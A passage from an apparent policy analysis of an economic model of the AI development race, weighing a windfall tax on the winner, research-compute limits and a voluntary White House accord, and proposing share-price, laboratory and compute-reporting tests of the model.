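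By this calculation, a two-thirds tax on the winner has about the same effect as a one-year delay, but the government would be less sure of the tax's result. If a head start improved a developer's odds by twice as much as Gan assumes, the same tax would leave the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent. A limit on research would slow developers by the same amount however much they hoped to win.

A developer that secretly broke a limit on research compute would gain a head start, but a tax on the prize would reduce the temptation to cheat. With the two-thirds tax, developers would choose to put about 8 percent of their compute into research, so the one-year rule would barely restrict them further. The two policies could therefore work better together, though a government would have to monitor research compute and collect a tax on future profits.

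Voluntary promises look less reliable. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't restrict the speed of development. Even if the audits made every developer put a quarter of its compute into safety, developers would race harder, which would undo some of the safety benefit.

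In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too. But in Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times B, and they speed up if it is worth less. A two-thirds tax on the winner would reduce the prize to B, so it could make a lone developer's restraint less effective.

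Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer could make the race safer in some circumstances. A windfall tax could help fund such a developer, but the money would arrive only after someone had won the race.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could use share prices to estimate how much being first is worth. Gan's numbers imply that a developer that unexpectedly gained a one-month lead over two equal rivals would become about 2.5 percent more valuable, and each rival would lose about half that percentage. Researchers could check this whenever Anthropic or a listed competitor released a model that was clearly better than expected, after subtracting the change in AI shares generally. If prices barely moved, being first would be worth little, so there would be little to tax, and something else would have to explain why developers hurry.

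A laboratory experiment could cheaply test the effect of deductions. Groups of three people would compete for a cash prize, and only the rules on who could deduct their spending would vary. In theory, a 50 percent tax would leave spending unchanged if everyone could deduct, with full refunds for the losers, cut it by 31 percent if only the winner could deduct, and halve it if nobody could. Another version could let participants choose between speed and safety, and compare a tax on everyone's winnings with a tax on first prize alone. Volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like the heads of AI companies, but if they responded the same way to both taxes, the case for a carefully targeted windfall tax would be weaker.

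If a government passed such a tax, the most direct evidence of whether it slowed the race would be how developers then used their compute. They would need to report, at least to a regulator, what shares went to training more capable models, to safety research and to serving customers. If the training share fell at taxed developers and did not rise at untaxed ones, that would suggest the tax had slowed the race. If the safety share also fell, the slowdown might not have made anyone safer.

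Internal minutes and emails from the weeks before a release could help show whether executives who shortened safety tests were worried about revenue, a rival company's values or China. A windfall tax could change how executives weigh revenue, but it would do little about the other two concerns.
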